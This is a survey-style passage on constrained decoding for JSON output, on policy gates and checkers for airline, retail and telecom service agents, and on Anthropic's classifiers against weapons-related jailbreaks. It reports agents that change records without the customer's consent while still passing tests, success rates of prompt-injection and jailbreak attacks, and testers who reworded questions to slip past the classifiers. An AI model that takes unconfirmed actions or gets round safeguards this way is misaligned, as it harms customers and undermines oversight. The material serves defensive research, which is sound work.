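With constrained decoding, a developer can use a new format without further training by sending its schema with the request. In 2024, OpenAI needed less than 10 seconds to process a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. This delay affected only the first request with a given schema, because the company stored the result for later ones.

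Some schemas are too complex to process. Anthropic stops processing a schema after 180 seconds and allows at most 24 optional fields per request, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar.

The filter also slows the model slightly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that two open models took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long to generate output with the filter. Verma had predicted that they would take at least twice as long.

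### Exceptions to the guarantee

A model may refuse an unsafe request, and its refusal does not have to match the schema. OpenAI marks refusals so that the developer's software can recognise them.

A reply can also reach its maximum length before the JSON is complete. The filter cannot prevent this, because it keeps a valid ending possible but does not make the model reach one. In Schneider's terms, "no token breaks the format" is a safety property, but "the reply is eventually complete" is not. For example, in OpenAI's older JSON mode, if the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may write only spaces, which JSON permits, until it reaches the limit.

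The third exception on OpenAI's list is a wrong value in a correct format. Suppose the invoice in the example has no total, and the model gives `unknown` a probability of 0.90 and all numbers together 0.10. The filter removes `unknown` and rescales the numbers' probabilities to sum to 1, so the model makes up a total. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model what to return when the input does not fit the schema. Developers can also let the field be empty.

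Wrong values are common. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On 115 audio tasks, having the providers enforce the schema changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points for three models. With enforcement, the rate of acceptable JSON rose to 87% and 96% for two Gemini models but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. Refusals, unfinished replies or unsupported parts of the schema could explain why the rate did not reach 100%.

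Anthropic lists two further gaps. When a field must contain one of several fixed phrases, the model may capitalize the phrase incorrectly. The grammar also cannot enforce numerical limits, such as a minimum of 100. Anthropic's software for developers moves these limits into the field's description, where the model can read them. Some versions also check the finished reply against the limits, in addition to the grammar's check during generation.

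### The dispute over quality

A guaranteed format could still make the answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had five models answer reasoning and classification tasks in free text and in several structured formats. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. On classification tasks, a strict format often did no harm and sometimes helped, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

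The order of the fields explained part of the loss. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. Developers can now avoid this by putting the reasoning field first in the schema.

The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the study had not compared the formats fairly. One of Tam and colleagues' results also suggests that the filter was not the main problem. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 91.7% when the provider enforced a schema.

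*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. Across six open models, asking lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

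#### How the filter distorts probabilities

Separate research found that the filter can distort the choice between valid replies. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a format that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Suppose the model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so each of the 32 possible strings is equally likely. If a developer rejected invalid strings and tried again, each valid string would appear 1/17 of the time. The filter instead allows either digit at the first step, so half the strings begin with 0. It then forces the other four digits of those strings to be 0, so 00000 appears half the time.

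The example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports the effect in a real model, Mixtral. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time. With the format enforced, it did so only 30% of the time, because a string that started with 0 could no longer end with 1.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. If the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same, and the format permits the right answer, the filter cannot make that answer less likely. Let P be the answer's probability without the filter, and let Z₁ to Zₙ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step towards it. With the filter, the answer's probability is

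P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

which is at least P because no Z is greater than 1.

Both results are correct, as the binary example shows. The filter removes nothing on the way to 10000, so that string's probability stays at 1/32. It removes half of the probability at each of the last four steps to 00000, which raises that string from 1/32 to 1/2. A valid string is never less likely with the filter than in a single free attempt, but it can be less likely than if the model made free attempts until one was valid. Repeated attempts would raise 10000 to 1/17. A developer whose model usually gets the format right could therefore allow a free attempt first and turn on the filter only if that attempt fails.

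Another solution, from Özgü and colleagues, is to train a small program on 1,000 of the model's unconstrained replies to estimate how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending, and to adjust the token probabilities using these estimates. This brings the outputs much closer to the model's own probabilities, takes at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary filtering, and still guarantees valid output. Filtering can also distort the output because tokens do not line up with the units of the grammar. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy, and proposed a filter that avoids it.

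#### Reasoning inside the format

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the filter leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. If the model must reason inside the JSON, the filter may change that reasoning, for better or worse. The theorem also counts a right answer in the wrong format as a failure, while Tam and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tried to give credit for such answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the filter matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. It helped most when the schema included information about the answer, such as how many letters it must have.

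Verma found a much larger loss in one model. With the same request for JSON, turning on the filter lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on 200 mathematics problems from 80.5% to 55.2%, while Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 95.1% to 93.9%. The 25-point fall suggests that one of the theorem's conditions did not hold, perhaps because the filter also affected the reasoning. Developers therefore need to test their own model and schema with the filter on and off.

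Small models may be especially sensitive to output constraints. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion weights, following a schema can take up a substantial part of the effort needed for the task. But *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a filter closely matched to the target programming language helped small models more than large ones.

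The most reliable way to avoid the loss in accuracy is to let the model reason before it follows the format. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. When the model instead reasoned first in a hidden scratchpad, accuracy improved in 43 and worsened in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that turns on the filter after the reasoning ends, within a single reply, and it added fewer than 15 tokens.

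### Why training still matters

The filter can only choose among tokens to which the model gives some probability, so a model with little training in a format may produce a valid reply with no useful content. For example, when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another common format, on GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 percentage points. Instead of doing the calculation, it wrote in the answer field that one should proceed by algebra. With the same prompt and filter, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI had trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

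Developers can also train a model with the filter on, like the drone that learned with its safety layer in place. *GrammarRL* (2026) has the model write several replies under the grammar and rewards it for the quality of each complete reply. The model can then learn to avoid first tokens that are valid but lead to poor answers, such as the 0 in the binary example.

Training also has to teach the model what to put in the format. Verma tested models on calls to software tools, where a correct call needs the right function and the right inputs. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left its share of correct calls at 55.5%. A correctly formatted refund request may still violate company policy, and a JSON grammar cannot detect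 the violation.

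## Airline and retail service agents: checking each action against company policy

AI agents in customer service use a company's software tools to look up and change customers' records. An airline's agent might search for flights or change or cancel a reservation. The company writes a policy on what the agent may do, and the agent normally receives the whole policy in its prompt.

τ²-bench is a public test of such agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has some tools that only read records and others that change them. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, use 278 of its tasks, of which 50 concern an airline, 114 a shop and 114 a telephone company. Some tasks call for a change and others for a refusal. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets a list of written conditions.

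An agent can pass a test and still break company policy. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent might instead change a reservation as soon as a customer asks for a later flight. If the new flight matches the test's expected answer, the database is correct and the agent passes, even though the customer never agreed to the details. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found violations in 52 of the 239 retail runs that an agent passed. In more than half of the 52, the only violation was making a second change after a single "yes", which a looser reading of the policy would allow.

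### Turning policy text into rules

NOMOS places a gate between the agent and the company's software. A language model helps write the gate's rules but is not used when the gate applies them.

A program first splits the policy into clauses. The language model then proposes rules for each clause by choosing conditions from a fixed list and naming the tools each rule covers. People write the list and the code that tests each condition. The model turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights while the reservation is in basic economy. The model goes through the policy five times, and only rules that win a majority vote are kept.

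Before the vote, another program checks whether each proposed rule could work at all. It found structural defects in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Needs a detail that the tool call does not contain | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
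| Demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the lookup needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The last defect would have stopped the retail agent completely. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start, by email address or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up customers, until the agent had identified the customer. The checking program repairs such rules automatically by exempting any tool that can satisfy the rule's condition. This requires no language model and no proof, because people have already listed the tools that can satisfy each condition.

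To measure the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues turned them all off for a second set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required identification before any airline action, but the airline agent has no identification tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

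The repair checks one rule at a time, so the program accepts two rules even when each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

A rule can also be enforced correctly but misstate the policy. The telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

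The replay did not flag a smaller error in the basic-economy rule. The policy lets basic-economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, but the same tool handles cabin and flight changes, so the rule blocks both. It wrongly refused four upgrade requests in the recorded conversations. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations contain the same mistake, so they could not reveal it. Another language model found the error when it read the full policy and conversations.

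Missing rules are harder to notice than bad ones. The gate does not enforce a clause that has no rule, and the model proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

### Fewer violations, and fewer changes

The final gates have 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. When the agent proposes a call, the gate checks the relevant conditions against a record of facts, which takes about 3 microseconds. The facts come only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. If the gate blocks the call, it returns the rule and the policy sentence it is based on, and the agent can try something else.

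Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, in 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
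| Runs that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The size of the reduction depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. The figures in the table assume that every change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" may cover several changes the agent announced together, the rates are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail without a gate, and 2.6% and 5.3% with one. On this reading, the share of retail runs that succeeded without a violation hardly changes.

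Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the rules. In retail, 21 of the 40 involved two policy clauses for which the gate had no rule. One concerns where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

In retail, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, so the lower violation rate did not come from the agent doing less. In the airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 calls and the agent made only a third as many changes as it did without the gate, yet it succeeded more often. Many of the changes it no longer made would have left the database in the wrong state.

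However, the correct response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse, so an agent that politely refused every change could succeed in up to 48% of runs, almost exactly the gated agent's score. Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. With the gate, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, while its state-changing calls fell from 413 to 28. Since 46.8% of 250 runs is 117, at least 89 of its successes involved no change. The gate seems to have helped these agents mainly by stopping changes they should have refused, and much less by helping them complete permitted ones.

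Strict rules can also stop a legitimate request. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the call because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it handed the case to a person.

### A gate with a proof

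NOMOS checks that its rules can work but does not prove that the gate applies them correctly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, provide such a proof. They write the policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their gate, LeanGuard, uses three kinds of rule. A permit makes a class of actions available, a requirement must hold whenever it applies, and a prohibition blocks an action outright. The gate allows a call exactly when

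at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no rule produces an error.

Suppose a retail customer wants to exchange an item. The permit covers the shop's tools. Among other requirements, the order must belong to this customer, the shop must have delivered it, the agent must have read its status, and the customer must have confirmed this exact exchange. If the agent changes the item after the customer confirms, the confirmation no longer matches and the gate blocks the exchange.

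The condition about errors covers missing information. Suppose a rule forbids changes to cancelled orders and an order's status is missing. A carelessly written program might find no record of a cancellation and allow the change. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the change. In NOMOS, a prohibition lets a call through when the fact it needs is missing, so NOMOS handles clauses about confirmation and authorisation with preconditions, which block by default.

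For requirements about the past, LeanGuard can check whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, held at least once, or has held ever since some earlier event. It can also limit these checks to one order or customer, so that reading one order does not count as reading another.

Sankar and colleagues prove that for every policy and every history, the gate allows a call only if the call satisfies the mathematical definition of the policy. The proof covers all policies written in this form, so a company can change a rule without needing a new proof. It depends on the three conditions that apply to any exact checker: the Lean rules must express the written policy, the software that supplies the facts must report them accurately, and every call that matters must pass through the gate.

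The first two conditions are uncertain here. A language model drafted the Lean rules from the policy and people corrected them, but the proof cannot detect mistakes in that translation. The rules also cover only the parts of the policy that concern tool calls. In the tests, another language model stood in for a trusted confirmation screen, and some of the confirmations it recorded were wrong. A wrong confirmation can lead the gate to allow a change the customer did not agree to, even though the theorem still holds.

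#### Results on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, on all 278 tasks. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. With it, they carried out none, which follows from the design as long as every call goes through the gate.

This baseline of 33 calls in 1,390 runs is far lower than NOMOS's 234 calls in 250 runs, but the two studies used different agents and counted calls differently. Missing confirmations caused 61% of the refusals by NOMOS's airline gate, while Sankar and colleagues could not check confirmations in the recorded runs and left them out. Their baseline therefore probably contains well over 33 forbidden calls.

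Average task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when the gate refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it gave the violated rule and a hint. The drop with unexplained refusals is probably not due to chance (p = 0.007), but the smaller drop with explanations could be (p = 0.21). With explanations, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail and rose slightly in the other two domains. Part of the retail loss may come from a rule that is stricter than the written policy and lets the agent modify each order only once. That rule accounted for 158 refused calls.

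Explanations reduced pointless repetition. The model with 2 billion weights made 271 blocked calls when the gate gave bare refusals, often trying the same action twice, and 144 when the gate explained its refusals. Across all models, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times with explanations, compared with 34 times without them. Those 48 were only 9.1% of the refused actions, though the policy never allows many of the others.

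LeanGuard could in future suggest corrections itself. After the test, Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for small changes that would make refused calls acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, Lean found a correction and proved that the policy allows it, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

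### When harmless tasks need forbidden actions

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on seven of the 14 areas of work in DTap, a security test. The seven include telecoms, travel, finance and medicine. They allowed the agent to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything.

| | No gate | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on harmless tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Success of direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
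| Success of indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |

Direct attacks come from the user, and indirect ones from text that the agent reads during the task.

Success on harmless tasks fell because most of them require the agent to change something. An agent with read-only access cannot book a trip or place a trade, so success fell from 66.6% to zero in travel and from 86.7% to zero in finance. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely require a change, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In total, the agents failed 1,918 harmless cases with the gate that they solved without it. In 992 of these, all medical, the gate had blocked the patient's registration, which made the later steps impossible. Another 810 required a change that the agent had no permission to make.

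The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often LeanGuard would obstruct an agent with suitable permissions. For the same reason, it overstates how well LeanGuard would protect such an agent, as Sankar and colleagues acknowledge. A company that allowed bookings would have to let some changes through, and LeanGuard would then need to distinguish good bookings from bad ones. None of the 289 attacks that still succeeded changed a record. They caused harm through what the agent wrote to the user, which LeanGuard does not check.

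NOMOS also reduced success on harmless tasks in a different security test, AgentDojo. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its areas. The gate reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero in banking and from 70.5% to zero in workplace messaging. Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, but from 90.5% to 14.3% in messaging.

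The difference comes from one rule, which lets the agent act only on people, channels and web pages that the user has named. Banking customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid that person before. In messaging, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, and the gate refuses to open the web page because the user has not named it. The rule cannot distinguish a legitimate target that the agent found by reading from one that an attacker planted. Despite the zero in banking, the agent made a payment that the user had not requested in 2.8% of runs under attack. The policy allowed these payments because they went to someone already in the account's history.

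### Asking a language model about each call

Some policy clauses are difficult to express as exact conditions. A program can record that the customer wrote "yes", but it cannot easily determine whether the agent had first described the change properly. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model to check every state-changing tool call. This model receives the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for the tool that a language model prepared in advance. It approves the call or blocks it with advice on what to do next. It is a learned checker that reads its rules as text, like some of those that companies use for content moderation.

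By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. They prove how much a checker loses if it sees only the call. Let A be the call and p the probability that it complies, given the whole conversation. If the checker estimates this probability from A alone, its average squared error is higher than necessary by at least

E[Var(p | A)],

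the average variance of p among conversations that lead to the same call. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a confirmation and half do not. Then p is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, the best estimate from the call alone is 0.5, and the extra error is 0.25. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it should have made a change. With the conversation, it succeeded in 26%.

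PolicyGuard made agents more reliable, measured by the share of airline tasks they solved in all four attempts. This share rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guards written in ordinary program code, which had no access to the conversation, helped GPT 5.4 but lowered Claude to 58% and Gemini to 44% because they blocked too many legitimate changes. A separate checker also did better than asking the agent to review its own call, which raised GPT 5.4 only to 50%.

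In tests with PolicyGuard, all three agents solved each of the 24 refusal tasks in all four attempts, but this does not guarantee that they always will. When the conversation or the tool results contained misleading claims, GPT 5.4's score on these tasks fell to between 87.5% and 95.8%, which was still above its score without PolicyGuard.

Yu and colleagues compared their exact gate with a language-model checker they built from PolicyGuard's description. Task success was about the same with either. The checker needed 347 extra model calls over 250 airline runs and made each run 74% longer, while the gate needed no extra calls. When they replaced the checker's model with one they could run on their own computers, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate.

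A language model can also misjudge facts that a program would get right. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 calls that their hand-written rules had classified. The model's verdict differed from the rules' verdict on 77 calls, and in 30 of these the records showed that the model was wrong. For example, it rejected some cancellations on the grounds that the booking was more than 24 hours old, when it was 23 hours old. Another 43 differences came from different readings of the confirmation rule. A company could use exact rules for dates, amounts and ownership, and a language model for clauses about what the agent told the customer.

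### Guiding the whole workflow

A gate acts only when the agent proposes a call that the gate covers. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer has to carry out many steps on their own phone. The agent should diagnose the fault, then tell the customer what to do, then check the result. If it skips the diagnosis and gives the wrong instruction, it may never make a call that a gate could refuse. As in Schneider's analysis, a component that can only stop actions also cannot make the agent take the next required step.

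Kang, Yu and Hwang designed their later system, PolicyGuide, to cover the whole procedure. Before the agent goes into service, a language model converts the policy into a graph of steps and branches, and people check the graph. After each customer message, a second language model works out how far each request has progressed through the graph and tells the agent to do the first step it has not completed. A program stores each request's position, so the model does not have to reconstruct it from memory.

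The table gives the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four attempts.

| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Almost all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard is in telecoms, where 54% of the policy's requirements specify an order of steps, compared with fewer than 5% in the airline and retail policies. Kang and colleagues had two people work out the correct order of steps for 40 telecom tasks. PolicyGuide's agent both solved the task and followed the procedure in 56.2% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the agent alone and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

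Giving the agent the graph without the second model lowered its score on 40 retail tasks from 57.5% to 35%, while the full system reached 72.5%. The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation.

PolicyGuide is less strict than a gate. After each customer message, it removes the first unauthorised change and sends the agent a message listing what is missing. It then lets further changes through until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignored the message and repeated the call would make the unauthorised change. To enforce a hard constraint, a company would need to add a gate that never switches off.

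In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared informing an agent with restricting it. Their agents had to carry out the steps of a project when asked, without repeating finished steps or starting any too early. A Qwen model with 235 billion weights completed 38% of projects without an error when it had only the conversation. This rose to 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an explicit instruction at each turn, and 98% with a gate that also refused wrong steps.

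The benefit of a gate also depends on the agent. Zhang and colleagues built a gate from τ²-bench's airline policy. It raised the same model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a 35-billion-weight model that rarely broke the policy. In another test, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when an action was due. When a language model judged this and the gate enforced its judgement, the smaller agent performed worse than it did with only the conversation.

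### Training the policy into the agent

The other remedy is to train the agent on the policy until it can work without the full text in its prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, mainly to shorten prompts, because a large company's policy can run to about 50,000 tokens. After training, a short code in the prompt replaces the policy text.

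They generated artificial policies whose rules contain one, two or three levels of nested "if" conditions. Their basic method fine-tunes a model on 1,000 to 30,000 examples, each with the correct reasoning and tool calls. This method needs a lot of data. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, both models they tried had a success rate of 1% or less on the most complex rules.

The improved method adds an earlier training stage. A language model sorts the policy's statements into facts, rules of behaviour and conditions. It then writes paraphrases and questions for every statement, sample answers for the rules of behaviour, and many invented cases for the complex conditions. The agent's model trains on this material before the worked examples. With 1,000 examples, success on the most complex rules rose from zero to 36% for Qwen 2.5 and from 1% to 16% for Qwen 3.

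The next table shows the results with 30,000 examples. Both models have 32 billion weights. In the last two rows, the prompt contained new rules that changed part of the learned policy or replaced all of it.

| Model and test | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning only | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, policy unchanged | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen 3, policy unchanged | 53% | 36% | 47% |
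| Qwen 3, part of the policy overridden | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3, whole policy replaced | 53% | 0% | 5% |

Training helped Qwen 2.5 a great deal because that model could hardly follow the written policy. Qwen 3 did slightly better with the policy in its prompt than it did after training, although training shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%.

The main disadvantage of fine-tuning is that the model adapts poorly when the policy changes. In the override test, a model that had learned the old policy by fine-tuning alone never succeeded after part of the policy changed. A model trained with the improved method did better, but it still succeeded less than half as often as an untrained model that read the new rules in its prompt. Fine-tuning also seems to teach solutions to particular tasks more than the policy behind them. With the improved method, the model's score on questions about the policy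 fell from 59 to 13 out of 100 as the number of worked examples rose from 1,000 to 30,000.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in a simplified version where the customer states the whole request at once. With the policy in its prompt, Qwen 3 succeeded in 27.0% of tasks. Fine-tuning it on 282 of its own successful runs lowered the success rate to 23.5%. With the improved method, the rate was 28.7% and the input was 34.8% shorter. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain over the original 27.0% may be due to chance.

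### When the policy changes

Suppose an airline that has never allowed changes to basic-economy flights decides to allow them for a fee.

| Remedy | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| NOMOS | Convert the new policy text into rules and replay them over recorded conversations. If the rule about the fee needs a new condition, write code for it |
| LeanGuard | Rewrite the affected rules in Lean and review them. The general proof still applies |
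| PolicyGuard | Replace the policy text and generate a new checklist |
| PolicyGuide | Generate a new graph and have people check it |
| Training | Prepare new examples, train the model and test it again, or add the new rule to the prompt and accept a lower success rate |

Converting the airline policy for NOMOS took 40 calls to a language model, which cost nothing extra on the company's own computers and $1.02 with a commercial model. Liu and colleagues trained their models on eight high-end processors. For all five remedies, someone also has to confirm that the new version means what the company intended, which may take longer than the conversion.

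A gate cannot fully compensate for an outdated agent. In this example, the gate would allow the flight change, but an agent trained on the old policy may keep refusing to make it, just as a retrained ankle controller tends to stay within its old limit.

None of these studies compares a gate with training on equal terms. Yu and colleagues and Sankar and colleagues counted forbidden calls in long conversations, while Liu and colleagues measured task success on single requests, with different models. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same agent and policy, count violations as well as completed tasks, then repeat the test after changing a rule. It should also test the two methods together, since the gate would have fewer calls to refuse if the trained agent proposed fewer forbidden ones.

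Such a comparison would need a way to find violations that neither the rules nor the training examples anticipated. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains an outside auditor model to look for them and leaves the service agent unchanged. The auditor talks to the agent as a customer would and cannot see its prompt or tool calls. During training, a set of checkers examines the full record and rewards the auditor for violations. The first violation of a rule earns full credit, the second half, and later ones nothing, so the auditor learns to look for different violations instead of repeating one.

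Mishra and colleagues tested their auditors on a flight-booking agent with 20 rules. Over 50 conversations, the best auditor, with 4 billion weights, found violations of 12 rules, compared with 7 for an untrained model with 30 billion weights. When they rescored the results using only exact checks, trained auditors found violations of 11 rules, while a fixed set of test conversations found violations of one. A company could use the violations to write new rules for a gate or new training examples, and rerun the auditor after each policy change.

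## Weapons-related requests to chatbots: classifiers on top of refusal training

An airline can write much of its policy as exact rules, but no exact rule can determine whether an answer would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The same facts about a virus can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. To keep a chatbot from giving such help, a developer can train it to refuse, or train a second model to check its conversations. Anthropic does both and has measured how much each contributes.

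### Refusal training

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies, or on judgements about which of two replies is better. Refusal training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.

Refusal training works well when the request is plain. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on three lists of harmful prompts. Before any further fine-tuning, the models gave harmful replies to 0.2% to 4.7% of the prompts, depending on the model and the list.

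Refusal training is much weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by refusal training. The test was deliberately hard, since the researchers kept only prompts that had already drawn harmful replies from a model without refusal training, according to the full paper of the same title (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

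### From a written list to a classifier

Constitutional Classifiers are checkers that Anthropic trains from what it calls a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases this material and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds harmless questions from contractors, then fine-tunes language models on the whole set to recognise forbidden content. The chatbot's own weights stay the same. Sharma and colleagues found that the list of permitted topics was essential for keeping false blocks down.

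In the first version, one classifier checked the user's question and another checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer if the probability passed a threshold. It had to evaluate unfinished text because users see an answer while the model is still writing it.

Other developers can use the same approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a constitutional classifier with openly available weights, and its forbidden categories include weapons, fraud and self-harm.

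### Results of the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. None found a strategy that got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

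An improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate of the generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing than the chatbot alone and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each component added, using a sample of the prompts that the paid testers had written.

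| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and question classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because the testers often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model gave few of the forbidden details. The sample therefore understates how dangerous an unprotected model is, but it still shows that the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that refusal training let through.

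The test also showed that the protection depends on the software that acts on the classifiers' decisions. Because of a programming error, participants received up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text.

### Judging the answer together with the question

A classifier sometimes can't judge an answer without seeing the question. "Double the second quantity and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread or about a poison. A classifier that reads only the question can't take the chatbot's answer into account. In the customer-service tests, a checker that saw only the agent's tool call similarly lacked context.

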